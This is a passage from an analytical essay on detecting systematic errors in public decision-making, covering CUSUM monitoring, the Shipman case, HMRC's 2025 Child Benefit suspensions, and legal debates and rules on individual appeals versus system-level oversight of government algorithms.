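A control chart treats each week separately, so a small change can go unnoticed for a long time. If the flaw added only 8 refusals a week, the count would go above 192 about once in 77 weeks, and the office would wrongly refuse an average of about 600 people before the first alarm.

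A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one case to the next. The office chooses a baseline error rate, p₀, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, p₁. It keeps a score that starts at zero and changes after every case:

new score = max(0, old score + w)

Here w is ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) if the decision was wrong and ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) if it was right. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of right decisions cannot offset a later deterioration.

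Suppose auditors normally find errors in 10% of the decisions they check, and the office wants to know if the rate doubles to 20%. Each wrong decision adds 0.69 to the score and each correct one subtracts 0.12. The office investigates when the score passes 3.

| Case | Decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.69 |
| 3 | right | 0.58 |
| 4 | right | 0.46 |
| 5 | wrong | 1.15 |
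| 6 | wrong | 1.84 |
| 7 | right | 1.73 |
| 8 | wrong | 2.42 |
| 9 | wrong | 3.11 (alarm) |

If the error rate has doubled, the alarm sounds after an average of about 50 cases. At the normal rate, a false alarm happens once in several hundred cases. Statisticians call these two waits average run lengths. Because a higher threshold lengthens both, *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes the choice of threshold as a compromise between them.

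*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, describes a version of the test by Steiner and colleagues that accounts for each patient's expected risk of death. If the test looks for a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a 1% risk adds 0.68 to the score, while the death of a patient with a 50% risk adds 0.29. Surgeons therefore don't trigger an alarm just by accepting difficult cases.

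The baseline usually comes from earlier years. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used births from 2001 to 2004 to set the expected share of newborns in poor condition, then monitored births in 2005. They tracked first-time mothers separately from other mothers.

Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has used such tests to produce monthly alerts on deaths in English hospitals, covering 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. According to the team's paper *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, the alerts were critical in prompting the first investigation of Stafford Hospital. Inquiries later found severe failings in emergency care there.

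### Harold Shipman's patients

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients before his arrest in 1998. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a test closely related to the cumulative sum to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the baseline death rate.

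The choice between these dates matters because an alarm at the end of 1985 might have saved nearly 200 people, while one in 1997 would have come only about a year before Shipman's arrest. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe a woman he killed in January 1986 as the 65th of his 260 confirmed or probable victims. According to Stuart Ritchie's review in *The Spectator*, Spiegelhalter later concluded in a book that using his model would have stopped Shipman by 1984 and saved 175 lives. That conclusion gives an earlier date than either in the paper and leaves out the later, less favourable one.

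Spiegelhalter and Best wrote that Shipman was detectable in 1985 "only theoretically", because nobody had data on death rates among individual family doctors' patients. A team at Imperial College later assembled such data for 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold even after the team adjusted for patients' ages, so it widened its allowance for differences between patients that the records did not show. Twelve doctors still triggered an alarm. One was Shipman, and the other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. If the same proportion held among the 27,000 or more family doctors in England and Wales, about 300 who had done nothing wrong would trigger an alarm. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason for careful inquiry rather than as an accusation.

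Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues also applied their method to data on heart surgery on babies in Bristol, where an alarm could have been raised after the publication of a national register of operations in 1991. Raising it required knowing how many deaths to expect, as well as how many had occurred.

### Travel records and Child Benefit

When the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants in 2025, it had its own baseline from running the same exercise on a smaller scale the year before. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*, published in June 2026 by the National Audit Office, the independent body that audits British government spending.

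HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. After a claim begins, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a claimant has moved abroad. To find such cases, HMRC asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, to match its claimants with airline passenger records. The Home Office returned the names of people who appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

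These records show who intended to travel, so they may include people who cancelled or missed their flight. They also left out ferry and train journeys, so someone who flew to France and came home through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have returned. The Home Office told HMRC that the data alone could not establish where anyone lived.

For the pilot, which ran from March to December 2024, HMRC submitted a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Experienced staff checked the matches against Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system employers use to report wages and deduct tax, and dropped people who still had a job in the UK. HMRC then opened an enquiry into each remaining case, suspended payments immediately and asked for proof of residence.

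In May 2025, staff planning a national rollout decided at a workshop to move the PAYE check to the end of the process. The experienced staff they had counted on were not yet available, and the planners thought the check was too complicated for the temporary replacements. No senior official had overall responsibility for the exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change. HMRC also replaced the letter to people who had travelled within the European Economic Area with an untested 14-page version containing more than 70 questions.

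The third change was accidental, and extended the Home Office data to cover possible absences over the previous five years instead of the last 12 months. The longer period made it more likely that a match would involve someone who had long since returned, or a child born after the absence. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the Home Office was matching about the same share of claimants as in the pilot. HMRC had compared the match rate with its baseline, but that rate did not measure whether the matches were correct.

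HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, since staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. But staff suspended payments every time they opened an enquiry, so the data match had nearly the same effect as an automated decision.

By mid-October, claimants, MPs and journalists were reporting wrongful suspensions. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It brought back a simplified PAYE check, which led it to restore 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm by phone, without sending documents, that they lived in the UK.

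### Shares of different totals

Several percentages from the Child Benefit exercise have different denominators, so they cannot be compared directly. The National Audit Office made the two stages comparable by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including those the PAYE check removed.

| | Pilot | First rollout (as of April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
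| Confirmed eligible by other means | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

HMRC reported that 61% of the pilot's cases were ineligible. It calculated this by dividing the same 2,245 people by the 3,656 enquiries it opened after the PAYE check. In the rollout every match led to an enquiry, so the right pilot figure to compare with the rollout's 38% is 54%. The share of matches either confirmed eligible or removed by the PAYE check was 46% in the pilot and 59% in the rollout. When the National Audit Office (2026) announced its findings, it referred to "over 8000" eligible claimants who had lost payments without warning. That number apparently excludes the 5,327 whom the PAYE check later cleared, although HMRC had suspended their payments too.

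Before the rollout, HMRC estimated that the exercise would affect less than 1% of all eligible Child Benefit recipients. This was true, but the same could be said of almost any targeted exercise, however badly it chose its targets. A figure from the autumn had a similar problem. According to the Treasury Committee (2026), HMRC reported that, as of 31 October, about 15% of the people whose payments it had frozen were known to be eligible. Most of the other 85% were still waiting for a decision. Among the cases HMRC had closed by then, about four in five were eligible.

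Complaints and compensation were even less informative. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one person for every 280 claimants who were either confirmed eligible or cleared by the PAYE check. It told the auditors that complaints had also stayed low. But HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and mostly paid it after a complaint. Someone whose benefit was restored after a phone call had little reason to complain formally about the weeks without it. HMRC also counted complaints about all its Child Benefit checks together, and that total did not rise even in October, when thousands of eligible families were without their payments.

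### What the average hid in Northern Ireland

People in Northern Ireland often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross a land border with no passport checks. The airline data record their departure from the UK but not their return. According to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, HMRC's pilot flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland, of whom only 28 had left.

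At the pilot's overall rate of 46%, we would expect about 59 of those 129 families to be eligible, with a standard deviation of 5.7. The actual number was 101, more than seven standard deviations higher. Splitting the pilot's results by region would have revealed the problem before the rollout began.

HMRC later opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). The 826 claimants were 3.5% of the rollout, so leaving them out would lower the overall share of eligible claimants by only about one percentage point. A chart of the national figure would not have revealed the high share in Northern Ireland.

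### How soon a test could have raised the alarm

In principle, HMRC needed very few cases to notice that the rollout was finding a smaller share of ineligible claimants than the pilot. Suppose an official takes the pilot's 54% as the baseline and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of completed cases that gives a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 38% is:

n = (1.645 × √(0.54 × 0.46) + 1.282 × √(0.38 × 0.62))² ÷ (0.54 − 0.38)² ≈ 81

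The official would expect about 44 of these 81 claimants to be ineligible at the pilot's rate and about 31 at the lower rate, and would raise an alarm at 36 or fewer. A cumulative sum with a threshold of 5 would also take about 80 cases on average, but would raise a false alarm only about once in 3,000 cases. HMRC opened 219 enquiries in its first week, so if their outcomes had been known at once, it could have found out whether the pilot's rate still held before it suspended the other 23,500 claimants' payments.

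The outcomes were not known at once. Claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC began deciding cases in October, so Marks's figures begin then. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then sped up in mid-September without waiting for the results. By the end of October it had opened nearly all of the 23,794.

The first results would also have been misleading:

| By the end of | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases |
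|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

HMRC could close an eligible case as soon as it found a current job or took a phone call, but most ineligible cases stayed open until January or February. A test on the cases closed by November would therefore have indicated a problem even if the rollout had been as accurate as the pilot. If 54% of all 23,794 claimants had been ineligible, and HMRC had closed eligible and ineligible cases at the same speeds as it actually did, only about 14% of the cases closed by November would have been ineligible.

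Officials did have a baseline. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal report from mid-November in which they still expected "around 64% of cases" to be ineligible. They were right to question the early figures, but their own expectation was also far too high. The pilot had found only 61% ineligible, even after the PAYE check had removed people with jobs.

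The early data also contained mistakes. HMRC told Parliament that 14,994 claimants had proved eligible by 30 November, then later reduced the figure to about 10,800. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that staff had wrongly counted cases that HMRC had assessed but never opened.

### Whether 38% and 54% measure the same thing

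The calculation also assumes that "ineligible" meant the same thing in both stages. The National Audit Office warns that the stages are not straightforward to compare. In the pilot, claimants had to send evidence, but from late October many could confirm their eligibility by phone. HMRC thinks this explains the lower share, and the auditors agree that it probably made eligibility easier to confirm. The simplified PAYE check also favoured claimants more than the original did. According to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, the minister Dan Tomlinson gave a similar reason for calling the rollout's data "not comparable with the pilot".

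The 38% therefore partly reflects the repairs HMRC made after noticing the problem. Without them, the share might have been closer to the pilot's 54%. If it had been 48%, the same test would have needed about 590 completed cases instead of 81. If it had stayed at 54%, no test could reliably have distinguished the two stages, yet HMRC would still have suspended payments to about 10,900 eligible claimants.

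The pilot's 54% was also not an exact measure of who had left the country. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of those it counted as ineligible may have been eligible. During the rollout, HMRC wrote to one mother who had never been to Spain, claiming that she had moved there. She told The Detail that she thought the letter was a scam and ignored it until her payments stopped. She got them back after phoning HMRC, but HMRC would have counted someone who never called as a correct detection.

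The most useful warning came from the pilot, before the rollout, and needed no statistical test. In the pilot, 46% of matches were wrong or unproven, and 1,411 of the 3,656 people whose payments HMRC suspended (39%) were eligible. HMRC took the remaining 61% as support for suspending payments immediately, because it had found only 50% ineligible in its other Child Benefit enquiries. On a control chart with the pilot as its baseline, this rate of wrongful suspensions would have counted as normal, so someone first has to decide whether the baseline is acceptable.

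### Faster signals and a slower rollout

Figures on calls from claimants were available sooner than decisions. Between mid-August and late September, weekly calls equalled 4% to 10% of active enquiries. The proportion reached 13% in the week beginning 29 September and stayed at 12% or more until the figures end in November. HMRC suspended payments to about 14,200 more people after that week. The rise was ambiguous, because the earlier figures were erratic and covered only a few weeks, and ineligible people may call too, but it was a good reason to check some files.

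Experienced staff could have done this even earlier, without waiting for any letters to come back, by running the old PAYE check on the first week's 219 enquiries. This would have been a small version of the random-sample audit. At the pilot's rate, they would have found about 28 people with a current UK job whose payments HMRC had just stopped.

A slow rollout limits the harm done while an office waits for answers. HMRC resumed in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, a separate team checking how staff had handled every case, and follow-up calls to claimants. It also restored the PAYE check at the start, added ferry and rail data, and gave people a month to reply before suspending anything. At 50 a week, opening 81 enquiries takes less than two weeks. If the answers took another two months, HMRC would have contacted about 500 people by then, compared with more than 13,000 at the same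 point in the first rollout. HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week in the second half of April.

### When the baseline is wrong

Even a slow rollout will not reveal a flaw that is already in the baseline. Suppose the invented office had misread tax refunds since the day it opened. Its records would show an average of 200 refusals a week, with control limits of about 165 and 235. The 40 wrongful refusals a week would already be included in that average, so they would never raise an alarm. The office needs a comparison from outside its own history, such as a similar office with different software or a set of cases that staff decide by hand, like the manual calculations that officials made before Robodebt.

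An office can look for flaws that affect small groups by keeping a separate chart for each group, but every chart adds false alarms. With 50 independent weekly charts, each with limits at three standard deviations, there would be a false alarm about every seven weeks. Limits at four standard deviations would reduce this to about one every six years, but a group of 20 applicants a week would then need a very large change to set off an alarm. For small groups, consulting someone who knows them often works better. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to advise people in Northern Ireland, told The Detail that it could have warned of the problem there if HMRC had consulted it.

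Baselines also go out of date as the population changes. In a recession, more people with low incomes apply for benefits, so the share of applications refused may fall and hide a new flaw. Risk adjustment can allow for this, but only if its data are sound. If the office predicts refusals from the income figures in its software, it will expect people whose tax refunds the software misread to be refused, so their refusals will look normal.

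An office that improves its system also has to update its baseline. In September 2026, Marks reported that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed in the second rollout were ineligible, and compared this with 39% in the first. But the second rollout, like the pilot, removes people with UK jobs before opening an enquiry, so the pilot's 61% is a closer comparison. The new result is low compared with that figure, though it may still change considerably because most of HMRC's almost 4,100 enquiries had no outcome yet.

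## Whether monitoring can replace individual review

An office can use a control chart or an audit to detect that its decisions have become worse, but to restore a person's payment, someone has to look at that person's case. Several legal scholars nevertheless argue that governments rely too heavily on individual reviews and should put more effort into checking whole systems.

Whether such checks could replace individual review depends on what the review is for. A review can correct the decision, give the person a hearing, explain the reasons for the decision and help the organisation improve its system.

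### What monitoring can and cannot do

Monitoring is usually the better way to improve a system. It can also correct decisions, but how many depends on the type of error. The invented benefit office wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year because it misreads tax refunds, and another 200 because of typing errors. If 20% of each group ask for a review and every review is right, the reviews correct 400 refund errors and 40 typing errors. If an auditor instead re-decides 400 refusals chosen at random, notices the refund problem and has the office search its records for everyone else affected, the office could correct as many as 2,000 refund errors, but only the typing errors that happen to be in the sample.

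| | Refund errors corrected (of 2,000) | Typing errors corrected (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reviews | 400 | 40 |
| Audit followed by a search | 2,000 | 8 |
| Both | 2,000 | about 46 |

The search helps people who never objected, as long as the records show who received a refund. But typing errors have no common feature to search for, so the audit corrects only the few that happen to be in its sample.

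The office has time for both monitoring and individual review. At half an hour a file, the audit takes 200 hours and the 2,000 reconsiderations take 1,000. Fixing the refund error will then prevent 2,000 wrongful refusals and about 400 objections a year, which saves 200 hours, as much time as the audit took.

Monitoring cannot replace a hearing. Someone whose form gives a misleading impression needs to explain it to a person who can change the decision, and a survey asking claimants whether officials listened to them does not provide that chance. Each person also needs a letter that explains their own case, even if auditors check whether an office's letters give adequate reasons, as the inspector general did for veterans' death claims.

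Many lawyers think a government owes people a hearing and an explanation even when these make no difference to the result. Both also have a practical use, because people know things about their own lives that no database contains. An applicant who earns £900 a month will see the mistake at once if she receives a letter that lists her income as £9,000, while an auditor would need her payslip to find it.

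### Mashaw and Huq on fairness in large systems

The American law professor Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that hearings do little to make a mass benefits programme fair. Most people never ask for one, and winning a case rarely changes how officials decide later cases. Mashaw thought fairness depends more on how well managers supervise ordinary decisions, and that the constitutional right to due process should include a system of quality control.

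This argument is strong for people who never appeal, since a hearing they don't request cannot help them. But it relies on managers who want to find errors and act on them. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had this kind of management in its quality review, which made no appreciable difference to how the Board's decisions fared in court. An appeal gives a person some power that doesn't depend on the managers' goodwill.

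In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to have a human decide instead of a machine-learning system: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the state's duty to treat them as individuals, and wider harms to society. He concludes that none of these justifies such a right. Human decisions can also be worse. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a program that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. The people who took over found far fewer defective pipes.

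Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a program is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. About 97% of the people it rates as 97% likely to be ineligible are in fact ineligible. If the program refuses 10,000 such people, about 300 will be eligible, even with perfect calibration.

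Huq's shorter essay in Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, sets a more demanding standard. A challenge would test whether the designers had accepted a high error rate, whether the errors fell mainly on vulnerable people and whether better technology was available. He thinks a compulsory audit or an ombudsman would enforce this standard better than individual lawsuits. But a system could pass all these tests and still refuse the 300.

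### Whether appeals make outcomes less equal

Huq also argues that individual appeals can make outcomes less equal, and sometimes less accurate. In 2020, for example, the International Baccalaureate canceled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated the grades of 175,000 students, partly from statistical data. Families with more money and confidence would probably find it easier to challenge a disappointing grade.

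Suppose 500 students from rich families and 500 from poor families receive estimated grades, and 50 in each group get a grade that is too low. If 60% of the affected rich students appeal but only 20% of the affected poor students do, and 80% of the appeals succeed, 26 rich and 42 poor students will still have the wrong grade. Appeals have cut the number of wrong grades from 100 to 68, but most of those left now belong to poor students. If another 200 rich students appeal against correct grades, and reviewers mistakenly raise a fifth of those grades, the total rises to 108, so the appeals have made the grades less accurate as well as less equal.

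The argument is weaker for benefits. University places are limited, so an undeserved grade for one student may deprive another of a place. A correct award to one benefit claimant does not reduce what others receive, and people who do not appeal are no worse off than they would be if nobody could appeal. Unequal use of appeals is therefore a reason to make appealing easier and to look for people who did not appeal, but not to abolish appeals.

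Huq adds that human review of an algorithm's results tends to create more mistakes than it removes, a finding he traces to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work. Meehl compared experts' predictions with statistical ones, so his work is only weak evidence about appeals in which the applicant brings information the program never had, such as a payslip.

Huq's own example of MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, also complicates the claim. Between 2013 and 2015 the software on its own labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those findings were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% were false. The two groups of claims may have differed, so staff involvement may not explain the whole drop, and 44% is still a terrible rate. Huq thinks the real question was whether any affordable system could have detected fraud reliably, which a reviewer with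 one claimant's file would have had no reason to ask.

### Decisions made before any case arises

Social media companies decide far more cases than any benefit office when they moderate content by removing or restricting users' posts. Evelyn Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that lawmakers wrongly imagine content moderation as something like a court, where moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users can appeal. She argues that companies make the most important choices earlier, when they design the system, so giving users ever more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre rather than actual accountability".

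For example, a company might set its filter to remove posts that the software rates at least 60% likely to break the rules, or only those it rates at least 90% likely. The lower threshold will remove many more harmless posts. A user who appeals may get one of them back, but the reviewer who restores it does not reconsider the threshold.

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Kate Klonick replied that Douek had attacked a simplified version of earlier research. Douek's "standard picture" of that research cites only eight works, and Klonick says none of them describes moderation so crudely. Scholars had been writing about moderation as a complex system for two decades. Klonick wrote one of the eight works, so she was partly defending her own work.

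Douek could be wrong about what other scholars said and still be right about appeals, so Klonick's other objections are more relevant to whether individual review works. She argues that individual decisions are parts of the system, so anyone who wants to understand the whole has to study them too. She also fears that presenting the two approaches as alternatives will undo protections for users that took years to win. And she is wary of Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation, because it would give the state more control over speech. This last worry applies less to a benefits regulator, since the state already makes benefits decisions.

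### When a human approves each decision

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how people should supervise government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably supervise them in the way these policies expect. The policies can make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

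Green's evidence concerns officials who approve or reject a recommendation when the software makes it, not people who review a decision after someone has objected. A tribunal judge has a complaint to consider and often new evidence, whereas an official who approves hundreds of recommendations a day usually has neither. The findings are therefore a strong argument against relying on routine approval, but a much weaker one against appeals. Green himself thinks that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context.

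He proposes making the main check before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human supervision will work, and could not use it until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This rule might well have stopped Robodebt, because officials would have had to defend income averaging in public even though their own comparison with manual calculations had shown it was unreliable. It would have been less likely to stop HMRC's Child Benefit exercise, because HMRC considered its pilot results good.

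### Someone refused by a very accurate system

Suppose the invented office has now fixed the refund error. It makes 30,000 decisions a year, and its only mistakes are the 200 refusals caused by typing errors, so it is right 99.3% of the time. One of the people wrongly refused is the applicant whose earnings a clerk entered as £9,000 instead of £900.

Mashaw's approach might lead managers to have clerks enter every figure twice, which would protect later applicants but not her. The system would probably be judged well calibrated under Huq's proposal. The public approval that Green recommends would have taken place before she applied. Douek would look at the system's design, which did not cause the mistake in her case. An audit of 400 of the office's 8,000 remaining refusals has a 5% chance of including her file. If she can appeal, however, she only needs to show a payslip to someone willing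 to read it.

Huq could reply that the appeal helps only those who use it. If 20% of the 200 ask for a review, 160 still go without the benefit. But the office could reach many of them by printing the income figure in every refusal letter, which would cost almost nothing.

Her claim is strong partly because the law settles what she is owed. If she earns £900, she qualifies. A borrower refused a loan because a model predicts default has no comparable fact to point to. If the data about the borrower were correct, the borrower may be able to dispute only the model, and Huq's proposal suits that situation much better.

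Landau and colleagues defend the right to contest a decision partly because challenges can expose systemic errors. They recommend that agencies track the number and subject of the challenges they receive, and that every system have an "off-ramp", a way to stop using it. A high rate of challenges may mean that the agency should redesign or abandon the system. They also want agencies to notify the public before adopting a system, so that people can challenge it as a whole before it harms many of them.

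The number of challenges is the least reliable of these signals. Only about one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, which might have looked like evidence that people were satisfied. The content of complaints is more useful, but an office that abolished individual review would lose most of it. The mistyped earnings in one applicant's case reveal almost nothing about anyone else's, but getting her own benefit should not depend on whether her complaint helps other people.

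### What the law requires

European data protection law mainly protects the individual. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly agreed to it or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, which includes many decisions about benefits, the law that authorises the decision must provide suitable safeguards.

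The GDPR does little about systematic errors. Its preamble encourages organisations to use sound statistical methods and minimise the risk of error, but is not binding by itself. Article 19 requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to tell everyone it has shared the data with, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. That could stop one person's false record from spreading between offices, but it does not correct the same kind of mistake in other people's records.

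In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to Article 22. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article still applies.

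The EU's AI Act puts more weight on monitoring. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The provider of such a system must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and the organisation using it must monitor it too. If that organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

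These rules do not yet apply to benefit systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the core requirements for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The 2030 date appears in a paragraph about existing systems, so a benefit office that introduces a new system in 2028 would probably have to comply immediately, although the law firm Cooley lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general.

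The AI Act also leaves out much of the software that has caused trouble. According to its preamble, the definition of AI does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Income averaging was a rule of this kind, so the monitoring duties would probably not apply to a European copy of Robodebt.

For online platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act combines both kinds of protection. If a platform removes a user's post, the user is entitled to reasons, an internal complaint procedure and access to an outside body that settles disputes. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from their content moderation. They must reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit. Platforms also publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse and how accurate their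 automated moderation is, so outsiders can track the overturn rate more easily than they can for most benefit offices.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers fixed rules as well as machine learning. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it. Green writes that the 2021 version required a human to make the final decision where the system was high-risk. The version amended in 2023 also required departments to tell people how they could challenge a decision, and to monitor results on a regular schedule for unintended outcomes. Of the four sets of rules, this one would fit a program like Robodebt best, although it is a government policy and not an act of parliament.

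### Whether losing one appeal triggers a search

None of these four sets of rules expressly requires an agency that loses an appeal to look for other people with the same problem. Article 22's safeguards cover only the person who objected. Under the AI Act, a lost appeal could give a benefit office reason to suspect its system, but the office would decide for itself whether one case was enough. A platform that restores a post must count the reversal, but it doesn't have to find the other posts that the same filter removed. A Canadian department might notice the pattern at its next scheduled check. Australia's new rules go a little further by requiring an agency to report what it has done about any systemic problem that the tribunal's president refers.

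Requiring an office to search for other victims after every appeal it loses would waste a lot of time. If the office searched for other victims of the clerk who typed £9,000, it would probably find none. A more practical rule would require the reviewer to record the cause of each mistake and whether it could affect anyone else, with a search required only if it could. In the comparison of reviews and audits, individual reviews corrected 440 of the invented office's refusals a year. At ten minutes each, these records would have taken about 73 hours, and the first reviewer to recognise a misread refund would have triggered a search for all 2,000 people.

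This rule would fail if every reviewer checked income on the same faulty screen, or wrote down "new evidence" when a claimant brought a bank statement. It would also fail if nobody affected by a flaw appealed. The office would still need to audit a random sample, using evidence from outside its own system.
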